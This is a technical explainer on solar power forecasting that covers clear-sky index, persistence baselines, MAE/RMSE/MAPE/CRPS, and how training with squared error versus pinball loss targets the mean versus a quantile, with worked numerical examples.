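# Pinball loss and mean squared error in solar power forecasting: what each trains a model to predict, and the effect on MAE, RMSE and MAPE

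## Solar power forecasts and how their errors are measured

Solar power forecasting predicts how much electricity photovoltaic (PV) panels will produce, from a few minutes to several days ahead. Forecasts matter because a grid has to match supply to demand at every moment, and solar output varies with the sun and clouds. They matter more each year as the amount of PV on the grid grows. Khan, Bakht and colleagues (2026) report in *Explainable AI for Solar PV Power Forecasting* that the world had more than 2.2 terawatts of PV by the end of 2024, and that PV met more than 10% of global electricity demand that year for the first time.

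Most modern forecasts come from statistical or machine-learning models, which developers fit to past data by minimizing some measure of error. Customers, journals and competitions often judge the finished forecasts by a different measure.

### Users and horizons

Grid operators use solar forecasts to decide how much other generation to keep ready and to avoid overloading lines. Energy traders use them to decide how much power to offer, and plant owners use them to plan when to charge batteries. Italy, Germany, Spain, Japan, China and the United States are among the countries that require day-ahead forecasts from large PV plants, according to the handbook chapter *Forecasting Solar Radiation and Photovoltaic Power* (Lorenz, Nouri et al., 2024). Roughly 80% of electricity trading takes place in day-ahead markets, according to *SolarSeer* (Bai, Fang et al., 2025). Some countries also fine producers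 for forecast errors. *Day-Ahead Hourly Forecasting of Power Generation from Photovoltaic Plants* (Gigoni, Betti et al., 2019) notes that some producers respond by forecasting less than they expect to generate.

The best source of information depends on how far ahead the forecast reaches. For the next 10 to 20 minutes, it is a ground-based camera that photographs the whole sky, with software that tracks individual clouds as they approach the panels. The camera covers only a few square kilometres, so for the next four to six hours forecasters use images from geostationary satellites to extrapolate the movement of whole cloud fields. Extrapolation does not capture clouds forming or dissolving. Beyond about six hours, most of the useful information comes from numerical weather prediction, which simulates the physics of the atmosphere and also produces ordinary weather forecasts.

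*Intraday spatiotemporal PV power prediction at national scale* (Lanzilao and Meyer, 2026) compared forecasts up to two hours ahead at 6,434 Swiss PV stations. Satellite-based models beat the European weather centre's ensemble, most clearly at the shortest lead times. SolarSeer, a neural network trained on satellite images by Bai and colleagues, extends the satellite approach to 24 hours ahead and has lower errors across the United States than an American weather model.

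### The sun, the clouds and the clear-sky index

Forecasters can calculate part of the irradiance, the power of the sunlight falling on a square metre of surface, but they have to predict the rest. The sun's position at any place and time is known years in advance, so a short formula gives a good estimate of the irradiance under a cloudless sky. Cloud accounts for most of the difference between that estimate and the actual irradiance. Bai and colleagues found that the shortfall from clear-sky irradiance had a correlation above 0.5 with cloud cover in 85% of the contiguous United States.

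Forecasters separate the two parts by division. The clear-sky index is

k = actual irradiance ÷ clear-sky irradiance.

The clear-sky index is close to 0 under thick cloud and close to 1 under a clear sky. It can go above 1, partly because clear-sky models are imperfect but mainly because clouds near the sun can reflect extra light onto the ground, an effect called overirradiance (*Benchmarking Deep Learning Methods for Irradiance Estimation from Sky Images*, 2025). For power, the index is the plant's output divided by what it would produce under a clear sky.

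The index also supplies a simple forecast to compare others against. Plain persistence assumes that output will stay where it is. Smart persistence assumes that cloudiness will stay where it is and lets the sun move:

smart persistence forecast for time t + h = k(t) × clear-sky output at t + h.

Suppose a plant produces 4 MW at ten in the morning, when a clear sky would give 8 MW. The clear-sky index is then 0.5. If clear-sky output at noon is 10 MW, smart persistence keeps this index and predicts 5 MW for noon, while plain persistence still predicts 4 MW. Lorenz and colleagues call this method "scaled" persistence and use "smart" for a version that averages the index over a recent period as long as the forecast horizon. The index is also useful in more sophisticated models. In the four-hour forecasts of *A Retrospective Study of Multiscale Power Residuals and Clear-sky-index Persistence*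 (2026), adding a clear-sky-index forecast reduced error more than any other addition tested in sequence.

### Point forecasts, probabilistic forecasts and the training loss

A point forecast is a single number for the output at a future time, such as 5 MW at noon. A probabilistic forecast describes the range of possible outputs. The full description is a predictive distribution, which assigns a probability to each possible output based on what is known when the forecast is made. Forecasters often summarise this distribution by its quantiles. Output has probability τ of being below the quantile at level τ, so there is a 10% chance that it will be below the quantile at level 0.1. The quantile at level 0.5 is the median.

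Khan and colleagues made point and quantile forecasts one day ahead for a 16 kW plant in Porto. Their quantile model predicted the 0.1, 0.5 and 0.9 quantiles of output for each hour. About 80% of actual outputs should have fallen between the outer two, but only 64.5% did. After the researchers widened every interval by a margin estimated on separate data, 81.7% did. Agreement between stated probabilities and observed frequencies is called calibration. It does not apply to point forecasts, which state no probabilities.

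The training loss is the quantity that a model is fitted to minimise. For neural networks and the trees in gradient boosting, it is usually the mean squared error (MSE), the average of the squared differences between forecast and actual output. The main alternative in solar work is the pinball loss, or quantile loss, which multiplies the absolute error by τ when output is above the forecast and by 1 − τ when it is below. Training with MSE moves forecasts towards the mean of the possible outputs, while training with the pinball loss moves them towards the τ quantile.

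An error metric, by contrast, is calculated after the forecasts are made and does not change the model. The same formula can be used as a loss function and as an error metric, so the two are easy to confuse. For example, a model can be trained on MSE, and the square root of MSE, RMSE, is one of the most common error metrics in the field.

### MAE, RMSE, MAPE and mean bias error

Write F for a forecast, O for the observed output and n for the number of hours. The standard definitions, as in the Solar Forecast Arbiter's *Metrics*, the documentation of a platform for evaluating solar forecasts, are:

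- Mean absolute error: MAE = (1/n) Σ |F − O|
- Root mean squared error: RMSE = √[(1/n) Σ (F − O)²]
- Mean absolute percentage error: MAPE = (100%/n) Σ |F − O| / O
- Mean bias error: MBE = (1/n) Σ (F − O)

MAE and RMSE are in the units of the forecast, here megawatts. MBE keeps the sign of each error, so a positive value means the forecasts were too high on average, and it can be zero when large errors cancel. MAPE divides each error by the actual output in that hour, so even small errors can become very large percentages when output is near zero.

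A small invented example shows the differences. A 10 MW plant has the same forecast on two days. On the first day, the forecast is off by 1 MW every hour. The second day is identical until clouds arrive at 2 p.m.

| Hour | Forecast (MW) | Output, steady day | Error | Output, day with cloud | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10:00 | 5 | 4 | +1 | 4 | +1 |
| 11:00 | 5 | 6 | −1 | 6 | −1 |
| 12:00 | 8 | 7 | +1 | 7 | +1 |
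| 13:00 | 6 | 7 | −1 | 7 | −1 |
| 14:00 | 7 | 6 | +1 | 1 | +6 |

On the steady day MAE is 1 MW, and so is RMSE. The two are equal only when every error has the same size; otherwise RMSE is larger. On the day with cloud,

MAE = (1 + 1 + 1 + 1 + 6) / 5 = 2 MW

RMSE = √[(1 + 1 + 1 + 1 + 36) / 5] = √8 ≈ 2.83 MW.

The miss at 14:00 alone doubles MAE and nearly triples RMSE, because it makes up 60% of the total absolute error and 90% of the total squared error. MBE rises from 0.2 to 1.2 MW. MAPE rises from 17% to 134%, because an error of 6 MW against an output of 1 MW counts as 600%.

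RMSE² equals the square of the bias (MBE²) plus the mean squared error that remains after subtracting the bias from every forecast. On the cloudy day that is 8 = 1.44 + 6.56, so removing the bias of 1.2 MW would lower RMSE only from 2.83 to 2.56 MW. Most of the squared error comes from the forecast being too low in some hours and far too high in another.

Real data show the same effect, though it is smaller. Hoff, Perez and colleagues (2012), in *Reporting of Irradiance Model Relative Errors*, compared a year of hourly satellite estimates of irradiance for Hanford, California, with ground measurements. Adding four far outliers, about 0.1% of the sample, raised RMSE by 12% and MAE by 4%. The size of an improvement also depends on the metric. Measured against a gridded reconstruction of past weather, SolarSeer's average irradiance error was 27% lower than the American weather model's by RMSE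 and 36% lower by MAE.

### Normalised errors

An RMSE of 2 MW is poor for a 10 MW plant and excellent for a 500 MW one, so most studies divide the error by some measure of the plant's size. The normalized errors are written nMAE, nRMSE and nMBE. The usual divisors are installed capacity and mean output over the test period, but Lanzilao and Meyer divide by the 95th percentile of each station's output, which makes stations of different sizes comparable without relying on a few extreme readings.

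A percentage error is hard to interpret without its divisor, because the choice of divisor changes the figure a great deal. In the invented case, the RMSE on the day with cloud is 28% of capacity and 57% of mean output. Hoff and colleagues tried six combinations of metric and divisor on the Hanford data, with and without the night hours, and the "percent error" of the same model ranged from 1.5% to 17%. They rated MAE divided by mean irradiance highest overall, partly because including or excluding the night hours does not change it. Khan and colleagues prefer to divide by capacity because, they argue, dividing by mean output inflates errors in winter, when output is low.

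When two forecasts cover the same plant and the same hours, dividing their scores by the same constant does not change their ranking. MAPE can reverse the ranking because its divisor changes from hour to hour.

### Forecast skill

Normalising corrects for the size of a plant but not for its weather. A mediocre model in a desert can have a lower error than an excellent one on a cloudy coast. Forecast skill deals with this by measuring a forecast against a simple reference for the same place and hours:

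skill = 1 − RMSE of the forecast / RMSE of the reference.

A perfect forecast has a skill of 1, one as accurate as the reference has 0, and a worse one has a negative skill. The usual reference is smart persistence. In the Porto test, smart persistence had an nRMSE of 22.74% of capacity and the best model, a small neural network, had 11.61%, which gives a skill of 0.49. A straight-line fit to the weather model's irradiance forecast alone reached 0.38, so most of the skill came from the weather model and the rest from machine learning.

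Skill depends on how good the reference forecast is. In Porto, smart persistence did no better than plain persistence (22.74% against 22.72%) because it carried cloudiness forward by 48 hours, and the weather had changed by then. Minutes ahead, smart persistence is very hard to beat when the cloud barely changes. *Deep Learning Multi-Horizon Irradiance Nowcasting* (2026) tested forecasts from sky images and found that on days of steady sky, the models' RMSE was low but their skill was mostly below zero.

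### When the loss and the metric differ

The Porto results contain one more pair of figures, and they are the most important for what follows. The neural network had the lowest nRMSE of the twelve machine-learning models in the comparison. It did not have the lowest nMAE. That belonged to a support vector regression, an older machine-learning method:

| Model | nRMSE (% of capacity) | nMAE (% of capacity) |
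|---|---|---|
| Neural network | 11.61 | 8.22 |
| Support vector regression | 11.80 | 7.54 |

The network is ahead by less than 2% on nRMSE, but the support vector regression is ahead by 8% on nMAE. Standard support vector regression minimises a loss that, past a small tolerance, grows in proportion to the error, whereas neural networks usually minimise the squared error. Part of the gap may therefore come from the training loss and not from one method being better at forecasting the weather over Porto. This comparison cannot settle that, because the two models differ in many other ways. It does raise the question of how training a model on one function of the error and judging it by another affects MAE, RMSE and MAPE.

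## What squared error and pinball loss each train a model to predict

A forecasting model turns inputs such as tomorrow's weather forecast, the hour and the plant's recent output into one prediction of the plant's power output. Hours with almost identical inputs can differ in cloud cover and therefore in output, but the model has to predict roughly the same number for all of them. Training selects the number with the lowest average loss, so the prediction depends on the loss function.

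A few lines of algebra are enough to prove that squared error trains a model to predict the mean and pinball loss trains it to predict a quantile. Y is the output in a future hour, which is still uncertain, and x is the forecast. Y has a mean μ, a median m and a standard deviation σ, which measures its spread around the mean. E[…] is the expected value, the average over all possible outputs weighted by their probabilities given the inputs.

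### Why squared error leads to the mean

Split the error into two parts, Y − x = (Y − μ) + (μ − x), and square it:

(Y − x)² = (Y − μ)² + 2(μ − x)(Y − μ) + (μ − x)²

Now take the expected value of each term. The first becomes the variance, σ². The middle one disappears, because Y − μ is zero on average. The last contains nothing uncertain and stays as it is. So

E[(Y − x)²] = σ² + (x − μ)².

The forecast does not affect σ², which depends only on how uncertain the hour is. The other term is zero when x = μ and positive otherwise, so expected squared error is lowest at the mean. The mean also gives the lowest RMSE, because taking a square root does not change which value is smallest.

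Errors above and below the mean cancel, so a linear model with a constant term, fitted by squared error, has a mean bias error of zero on its training data.

Other losses also train a model to predict the mean. *Making and Evaluating Point Forecasts* (Gneiting, 2010) describes the whole family, known as Bregman functions. Savage proved in 1971 that squared error, up to a constant multiple, is the only member that depends on the forecast error alone. A developer who wants to predict the mean and penalize a 1 MW miss equally at every level of output therefore has to use squared error.

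### Why pinball loss leads to a quantile

The pinball loss at level τ is τ(Y − x) when output Y is above the forecast x and (1 − τ)(x − Y) when it is below.

Suppose the forecaster raises x by a tiny amount δ, and let P be the probability that output is below the forecast. If output turns out above the forecast, the error shrinks by δ and the loss falls by τδ. This happens with probability 1 − P. If output turns out below the forecast, the error grows by δ and the loss rises by (1 − τ)δ. This happens with probability P. The expected change in the loss is

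(1 − τ)δP − τδ(1 − P) = δ(P − τ).

If P is the probability that the outcome is at or below the forecast, raising the forecast lowers the expected pinball loss while P is less than τ and increases it once P is greater than τ. The expected loss is therefore lowest when P = τ, which by definition makes the forecast the quantile at level τ. *The Earth Mover's Pinball Loss* (2021) gives the same result as a derivative.

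At τ = 0.9, pinball loss weights each megawatt of output above the forecast nine times as heavily as each megawatt below it. The forecast that minimizes expected loss is therefore the one that output is nine times as likely to fall below as above.

Sometimes a range of values satisfies P = τ. If a plant will produce either 2 MW or 8 MW with equal probability, every number from 2 to 8 is a median, and all have the same expected absolute error. By convention, statisticians take the smallest.

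When a model is fitted with pinball loss, the fraction of training observations below its fitted values is almost exactly τ. Koenker (2017), in *Quantile regression 40 years on*, shows this for a linear model with a constant term. With n data points and p coefficients, between τn − p and τn observations lie strictly below the fitted values, unless the data points align unusually. If such a model had five coefficients and were fitted at τ = 0.1 to 4,000 daylight hours, output would be below the forecast in 395 to 400 of those hours.

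Both derivations assume that the expected loss is finite. This requires a distribution with a finite mean for pinball loss, as *Deep Quantile and Deep Composite Model Regression* (2021) points out, and a finite variance for squared error. A solar plant's output always meets both conditions because it stays between about zero and the plant's capacity.

### Pinball loss at 0.5 and MAE

At τ = 0.5 the two weights are equal, and the pinball loss becomes 0.5 × |Y − x|, half the absolute error. Multiplying a loss by a positive constant does not move its minimum, so training on pinball loss at level 0.5 is the same as training on MAE, and both train the model to predict the median.

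At level 0.5, pinball loss is half the absolute error, so a model with an average pinball loss of 0.4 MW has an MAE of 0.8 MW. Its gradients are also half as large, so a learning rate that suits one loss may be too large or too small for the other.

### The origin of the loss

Fitting a line by absolute errors is an older method than fitting it by squared errors. Koenker writes that Boscovich, in the 18th century, and later Laplace fitted straight lines by minimising the sum of absolute errors while keeping the average error at zero. Edgeworth dropped that restriction in 1888. His method attracted little interest until the 1950s, when researchers recognised it as a linear program, a type of problem that computers could solve efficiently.

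All of this work concerned the median. *Regression Quantiles* (Koenker and Bassett, 1978) extended it to every other quantile. Each quantile of a list of numbers is a number that minimises the tilted absolute loss derived above, and the paper replaced that single number with a linear function of the inputs. The result, quantile regression, estimates how any chosen quantile changes with the inputs, and fitting by absolute error is the special case for the median. Modern solar models keep the loss and replace the linear function with a neural network or a set of decision trees.

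### Consistent metrics

The same mathematics applies to judging forecasts. Because expected squared error is lowest at the mean, a forecaster who reports the median will tend to have a higher RMSE than one who reports the mean, even if both know the exact probability of every possible output.

Gneiting builds a general theory on this point. A metric S is consistent for a quantity T, such as the mean or the median, if

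E[S(T, Y)] ≤ E[S(x, Y)]

for every forecast x and every predictive distribution in the class under study. It is strictly consistent if no other value does as well as T. Squared error is consistent for the mean, absolute error for the median, and pinball loss for the quantile at its level. The absolute percentage error behind MAPE is consistent for an unusual quantity that is usually below the median.

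Anyone who requests a point forecast therefore has to either announce the metric in advance or name the quantity they want and use a metric that is consistent for it. If a contest uses several metrics that are consistent for different quantities, Gneiting recommends letting entrants submit a different forecast for each.

A simulation in the same paper shows what can happen otherwise. Three forecasters predict the value of a highly volatile asset on 100,000 successive days. The statistician knows how the data are generated and predicts the true mean each day. The optimist always predicts 5 and the pessimist always predicts 0.05.

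| Forecaster | MSE | MAE |
|---|---|---|
| Statistician | 5.07 | 0.97 |
| Optimist | 22.73 | 4.35 |
| Pessimist | 7.61 | 0.96 |

The pessimist, who ignores all the available information, has the lowest MAE. The asset usually has a low value and occasionally a very high one, so its median is less than half its mean. If the statistician knew the metric was MAE and reported the median instead of the mean, the statistician's MAE would fall to 0.86, comfortably the lowest.

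People often ask for a forecast without naming the metric or the quantity to forecast. *Of Quantiles and Expectiles* (2015) notes that it is rarely obvious which quantity to report. *Point forecasting and forecast evaluation with generalized Huber loss* (Taggart, 2021) describes how Australia's Bureau of Meteorology asked its staff to forecast daily maximum temperatures but had no policy on whether to give a mean, a median or something else.

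To make a network predict a particular quantity, the developer trains it with a loss that is strictly consistent for that quantity. Tyralis, Papacharalampous and colleagues (2023) use this principle in *Deep Huber quantile regression networks* to design networks that predict quantities between quantiles and means.

### How much a mismatch can cost

If a forecaster knows the exact distribution and reports its median m, the expected squared error is σ² + (m − μ)², where μ is the mean and σ² is the variance. Reporting the median instead of the mean therefore raises RMSE by an amount that grows with the distance between the two.

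The distance is never more than one standard deviation. The proof is a chain of three inequalities:

|μ − m| = |E[Y − m]| ≤ E|Y − m| ≤ E|Y − μ| ≤ σ

The first inequality holds because positive and negative errors can cancel in an average, and taking absolute values prevents this. The second holds because no prediction, including the mean, has a lower expected absolute error than the median. The third holds because the average absolute deviation is never larger than the root mean square deviation, just as MAE is never larger than RMSE.

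The median m is at most σ from the mean μ, so its expected squared error is at most 2σ² and its RMSE is at most √2, or about 1.41, times the lowest possible RMSE. The ratio gets close to √2 when the output has two almost equally likely values far apart, for example when a cloud edge will either cover the panels or just miss them. If the distribution has a single peak, the median is within about 0.77σ of the mean, and the ratio is at most about 1.26.

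The increase in RMSE is usually much smaller, because the formula squares the distance between the median and the mean. Forecasting a median 0.3 standard deviations from the mean raises RMSE by about 4%. In Gneiting's simulation, where the distribution has a very long upper tail, the distance is about 0.39 standard deviations, so forecasting the median would raise RMSE by about 7%.

The opposite mismatch is reporting a perfect mean to a judge who uses MAE. Moving the forecast from m to μ changes each absolute error by no more than |μ − m|, and the chain above shows that |μ − m| is at most E|Y − m|. So

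E|Y − μ| ≤ E|Y − m| + |μ − m| ≤ 2 E|Y − m|,

and the mean's MAE is at most twice the lowest possible. The ratio approaches 2 when one output is almost certain and a very different one is possible but rare. Such an hour has a low MAE under either forecast, so a large ratio there may amount to only a few kilowatts. In the simulation, the mean has an MAE 13% above the lowest possible.

These limits apply to whole test periods as well as to single hours, because if every hour is within the limit, their total is too. If the distribution in every hour is symmetric, the mean and the median are equal and the mismatch adds no error. The distribution of solar output is often asymmetric, partly because a clear sky limits how high output can go.

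### Gradients and outliers

The two losses also change a model differently during training. For each hour in the training data, the training algorithm calculates the gradient, the rate at which the loss changes as the forecast rises, and adjusts the model's parameters in the direction that lowers the loss.

| | Squared error | Pinball loss |
|---|---|---|
| Output above forecast | −2(Y − x) | −τ |
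| Output below forecast | 2(x − Y) | 1 − τ |

The gradient of squared error is proportional to the forecast error. The gradient of pinball loss depends only on whether the output is above or below the forecast, so errors of 0.1 MW and 10 MW in the same direction have the same influence on training.

On the invented cloudy day, the forecast errors were +1, −1, +1, −1 and +6 MW. Under squared error, the gradients have sizes 2, 2, 2, 2 and 12, so the one cloudy hour supplies 60% of the total. Under pinball loss at 0.5, each hour supplies 20%. If the developer corrects the forecast by subtracting a constant, squared error gives a correction of 1.2 MW, the mean of the errors. That correction would fall to 0.6 MW if the largest error were 3 MW instead of 6. Pinball loss at 0.5 gives a correction of 1 MW, the median, in both cases.

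This makes pinball loss more robust to outliers, as *Macroeconomic Forecasting and Machine Learning* (2025) explains for economic forecasts. Koenker explains that outcomes above or below the median can change without affecting it, as long as none of them crosses it.

Whether the robustness of pinball loss at 0.5 helps depends on what causes the outliers. A broken meter or an unrecorded inverter failure has nothing to do with the weather, so those hours should have little influence on the model. A sudden bank of cloud is a real event that will happen again, and a model judged by RMSE needs to account for the size of the drop in output. Squared error does this, while pinball loss at 0.5 mostly does not.

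A drawback of the constant pinball gradient is that, with a fixed learning rate, the forecast keeps jumping back and forth across its target. The gradient for a single hour stays the same size however close the forecast is. With squared error, the gradient shrinks as the forecast approaches the right value, so the adjustments become smaller. Averaging over many hours reduces the problem because the average pinball gradient, which is the share of outputs below the forecast minus τ, does approach zero. Lowering the learning rate towards the end of training also helps.

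Several popular gradient-boosting programs use the second derivative of the loss, as well as the gradient, to set the size of each step. The second derivative of pinball loss is zero wherever it exists, so these programs need a workaround.

### Huber smoothing

A common remedy is to round off the sharp corner of the pinball loss. Let u = Y − x be the miss, and let w be the usual pinball weight, τ if output is above the forecast and 1 − τ if it is below. The quantile Huber loss, named after the statistician Peter Huber, is

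- w × u² / (2κ) when the miss is at most κ
- w × (|u| − κ/2) when the miss is larger.

When the actual output is within κ of the forecast, the loss is a squared error with different weights for over-forecasts and under-forecasts, and its gradient shrinks to zero as the error does. When the error is larger than κ, the gradient is the same as for pinball loss.

Dabney, Rowland and colleagues (2017), in *Distributional Reinforcement Learning with Quantile Regression*, introduced this loss, multiplied by κ, for a system that learns to play Atari video games. They suspected that the constant gradient near zero was limiting their neural network. With smoothing, the system's median score across the games was 33% higher than the previous best algorithm's. The two algorithms also differ in other ways, so smoothing does not account for the whole gain. *Automatic Inference of the Quantile Parameter*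 (2015) describes a form whose rounded region is wider on one side than the other. It also gives another reason for smoothing, which is that plain quantile loss makes the fit pass exactly through some of the data points, while the smoothed loss allows small errors everywhere.

Smoothing changes what the model predicts. Taggart shows that at level 0.5, where the weights are equal, the target is the value at which the errors, capped at κ, average to zero. This value lies between the median and the mean, approaching the median as κ shrinks towards zero and the mean as κ grows. At other levels, increasing κ moves the target from the quantile towards the expectile, the value that minimises an unequally weighted squared error. Output does not generally stay below the 0.9 expectile 90% of the time, so a large κ can spoil the calibration of a quantile forecast.

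If the quantile is unique, the smoothed target is at most κ away from it, because smoothing changes the gradient only for outputs within κ of the forecast. With κ at 1% of a plant's capacity, the forecast moves by at most 1% of capacity. *Q-learning for Quantile MDPs* (2024) warns against replacing the quantile loss with the smoothed loss in decisions about risk, and shows that the smoothed loss can still have more than one minimum. In its example, the outcomes −1 and 1 are equally likely, the level is 0.5 and κ is 0.5, so every value from −0.5 to 0.5 minimises the expected loss.

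Malekzadeh, Plataniotis and colleagues (2024) note in *A Robust Quantile Huber Loss With Interpretable Parameter Adjustment* that developers often choose κ by rule of thumb or by trying several values. They propose setting κ from an estimate of the noise in the data instead.

Australia's Bureau of Meteorology uses Huber loss as an error metric. Its staff believed that the public did not mind temperature errors of about 1°C, minded errors of 4 or 5°C a great deal, and saw little difference between 8 and 9°C. They therefore preferred five errors of 1°C to four perfect forecasts and one error of 4°C. They also preferred one error of 9°C and a perfect forecast to errors of 8 and 4°C. Taggart shows that neither MAE nor MSE agrees with both preferences:

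| Metric | Five errors of 1°C | Four perfect forecasts, one error of 4°C | One error of 9°C, one perfect forecast | Errors of 8°C and 4°C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MAE | 1 | 0.8 | 4.5 | 6 |
| MSE | 1 | 3.2 | 40.5 | 40 |
| Mean Huber loss (threshold 3°C) | 0.5 | 1.5 | 11.25 | 13.5 |

MAE ranks the first pair the wrong way round and MSE the second. Huber loss gets both right, and the Bureau adopted it.

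### From pinball loss to CRPS

Pinball loss at one level judges one quantile. To judge a whole predictive distribution, forecasters average the loss over all levels. Write q(τ) for the quantile that the forecast gives at level τ. The continuous ranked probability score is

CRPS = 2 ∫₀¹ (pinball loss of q(τ) at level τ) dτ.

The expected pinball loss at each level is lowest at the true quantile, so the expected CRPS is lowest when every predicted quantile is correct. Some solar networks train on pinball loss at many levels at once, which is approximately the same as training on CRPS.

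The factor of 2 makes the score comparable with MAE. A point forecast x is a distribution with all of its probability at x, so all of its quantiles equal x. If the output Y is above x, the integral is 2 × (Y − x) × ∫τ dτ = Y − x. If Y is below x, the same calculation gives x − Y. The CRPS of a point forecast is therefore its absolute error, and the average over many hours is the MAE. This means a probabilistic forecast's CRPS of 0.6 MW can be compared directly with a point forecast's MAE of 0.8 MW.

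Some publications leave the factor out. *Decompositions of the mean continuous ranked probability score* (Arnold, Walz and colleagues, 2023) omits it from the integral, although the paper's own definitions require it. Comparing scores from different papers therefore requires checking which convention each one uses.

CRPS also has a form based on squared error. For each power level z, the forecast gives a probability that output will be at or below z, and the outcome is 1 if it is and 0 if it is not. Squaring the difference between the two and integrating over all values of z gives the same score. To separate different kinds of failure, Arnold and colleagues split the average CRPS into parts for miscalibration, how well the forecasts distinguish one situation from another, and how uncertain the outcomes are. Two solar forecasts can have the same CRPS even if one has badly calibrated intervals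 and the other has reliable intervals that are too wide to be of much use.

In practice, a forecast has a limited number of quantiles, so the integral becomes a sum. *Bayesian Quantile-Based Correction and Synthesis of Hydrologic Products* (2026) takes S evenly spaced levels, from 1/(S + 1) to S/(S + 1), averages the pinball loss over them and doubles the result. Nine levels would be 0.1, 0.2 and so on up to 0.9, which give no information about the most extreme 10% of outcomes on each side. Those may be the outcomes a grid operator worries about most. *TabICLv2* (2026), a general-purpose model for data in tables, joins neighbouring quantiles with straight lines and calculates the integral exactly for each piece.

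### Ideal forecasts and fitted models

The theory describes the best possible forecast when the probabilities are known. When a model is fitted to limited data, training on a loss that doesn't match the metric can give a better score. For example, if the possible outputs follow a normal distribution, their mean and median are the same number, but the median of a large sample estimates that number with about 57% more variance than the average does. Training on squared error would then tend to give a lower MAE than training on absolute error.

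When the data contain more extreme values, least squares becomes the less precise method. Bassett and Koenker proposed estimators that are about as precise as least squares when the errors are normal and much more precise for a wide range of other error distributions. Quantiles far from the middle are harder to estimate than the median. At level 0.95, output exceeds the forecast in only about one hour in twenty, so a few hours strongly influence how high the forecast is.

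Models also have limited flexibility. A linear model trained on squared error cannot match the true mean for every combination of inputs, so it finds the closest linear approximation on average. Developers commonly stop training early or add penalties that keep the model simple, and both move its forecasts away from the exact minimum. The limits of 1.41 and 2 apply to a perfect median and a perfect mean, not to comparisons between imperfect models. A model trained on MAE can have a lower RMSE than one trained on squared error if, for example, the training data contain many faulty readings.

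The choice among metrics that are consistent for the mean matters when models are imperfect. They all rank the true mean best, but they may rank two flawed forecasts differently, as Taggart illustrates with weather forecasts.

The mean and the median both depend on the information available when the forecast is made. A better weather forecast usually narrows the range of possible outputs. The median is never more than one standard deviation from the mean, so the largest possible gap between them shrinks as σ does. With better inputs, the choice of loss therefore tends to change the forecast by fewer megawatts, although the gap can be just as large relative to the remaining error.

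## Why the best solar forecast differs for MAE, RMSE and MAPE

The choice between the mean and the median matters only when the distribution of possible outputs for an hour is skewed, as it usually is for solar power. Cloud can remove most of a plant's output but add very little to it, and in many places the sky stays mostly clear or mostly cloudy for hours at a time.

### Skewed distributions and double peaks

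Most of the evidence comes from records of the clear-sky index. Smith, Bright and Crook (2017), in *Cloud cover effect of clear-sky index distributions*, analysed 1.12 million hourly values from 63 UK weather stations. Their histogram has one peak near 1, from mostly clear hours, and another near 0.3, from mostly cloudy hours, with fewer values in between. *Weather at Sierra Negra* (2009) reports a similar pattern on a Mexican volcano, where sunlight as a fraction of its strength above the atmosphere peaked near 0.2 and 0.75, with a minimum around 0.55. A quarter of the hours there were clear throughout and a fifth were cloudy throughout.

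Broken cloud produces two peaks over much shorter periods. A cloud shades the ground beneath its shadow and scatters some of the lost light into nearby gaps, causing overirradiance there. Panels therefore receive either much less light than under a clear sky or slightly more. Mol, Heusinkveld and colleagues (2023), in *Observed Patterns of Surface Solar Irradiance under Cloudy and Clear-sky Conditions*, used sensor networks in Germany and Spain to measure such patterns, and found them at scales from 50 metres to 30 kilometres. The most detailed operational weather models have a resolution of about 1 km, so a forecast may correctly predict scattered cloud without showing which panels will be in shade at a given time.

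The two peaks merge as the solar plant gets larger. Anvari, Lohmann and colleagues (2015), in *Suppressing the non-Gaussian statistics of Renewable Power from Wind and Solar*, studied rapid measurements from Hawaii and Germany. A single sensor switched between a cloudy and a clear state, and the least common index value between the two was about 0.8 in Hawaii and 0.65 in Germany. Averaging over more sensors made this dip shallower. It almost disappeared in Hawaii, but the German field was too small for that. A rooftop system under broken cloud therefore has a more sharply divided distribution than a large plant. Averaging over time also makes the dip shallower, because an hour of broken cloud mixes sun and shade.

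The distribution of daily sunlight has only one peak in some climates. Muñoz and Ochoa (2021), in *Climatic traits on daily clearness and cloudiness indices*, compared 37 sites around the world. Humid boreal and cool temperate regions typically had two peaks, the humid tropics had one wide peak, and dry regions had one narrow peak. When the researchers separated rainy days from dry ones, the double peak disappeared at most sites, so knowing whether it will rain removes much of the ambiguity for a forecaster. Three sites still had two peaks on dry days. Two of these sites are in central Germany, where the researchers suspect fog and low cloud are the cause.

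Even a single peak is often lopsided. Smith and colleagues grouped hours by how many eighths of the sky clouds covered. When instruments recorded little or no cloud, most hours were near the clear-sky level, with a long tail towards low values. Under a fully overcast sky the tail stretched upwards because cloud thickness varies. The index can be as low as 0.07 under thick rain cloud and as high as 1 under thin cirrus. A tail usually pulls the mean further than the median, so a model trained on squared error will tend to forecast a little below the median in mostly clear hours and a little above it in overcast ones.

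The quality of the information also affects the skew. When a human observer reported a cloudless sky and the sun was high, the index was spread evenly around 1. Automatic stations use a laser pointed straight up, which misses cloud elsewhere in the sky. They reported cloudless skies in 14 to 19% of hours, compared with 1% for human observers. In the hours the stations reported as cloudless, the index still had a long lower tail, however high the sun was.

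Shen, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *On the statistical distribution of clear-sky index and solar radiation transmittances*, confirmed the asymmetry with one-minute data from 126 stations worldwide. They modelled the clear-sky index as a mixture of three skewed distributions, for clear, cloudy and overcast skies, which fitted significantly better than mixtures of symmetric bell curves in every climate.

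These histograms describe past weather. If a forecaster knew only the place, season and hour, the matching histogram would be the predictive distribution, but forecasters usually know more. A good weather forecast can reduce the two peaks to one. Both peaks are most likely to remain when the forecast reaches far ahead, or when the weather depends on one uncertain event, such as whether fog will clear.

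### One noon hour with three best forecasts

Suppose a 100 MW plant would produce 80 MW at noon under a clear sky. A forecaster gives the morning fog a 0.7 probability of clearing by noon and a 0.3 probability of staying, which would reduce output to 24 MW, a clear-sky index of 0.3. The median output is 80 MW because that outcome has more than half of the probability. The mean is 0.7 × 80 + 0.3 × 24 = 63.2 MW, which is neither of the two possible outputs.

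The expected scores of three possible forecasts are:

| Forecast | MAE (MW) | RMSE (MW) | MAPE |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80 MW | **16.8** | 30.7 | 70% |
| 63.2 MW | 23.5 | **25.7** | 63.7% |
| 24 MW | 39.2 | 46.9 | **49%** |

The three forecasts come from the same probabilities, but each scores best on a different metric. The 80 MW forecast is exactly right 70% of the time and misses by 56 MW otherwise, so it has the lowest MAE, 0.3 × 56 = 16.8 MW. The mean always misses, by 16.8 MW if the fog clears and 39.2 MW if it stays. Squaring gives a single 56 MW error more weight than these moderate errors, so the mean has the lowest RMSE. The 24 MW forecast has the lowest MAPE, even though that outcome is less likely, because a 56 MW miss counts as 70% when output is 80 MW and 233% when output is 24 MW.

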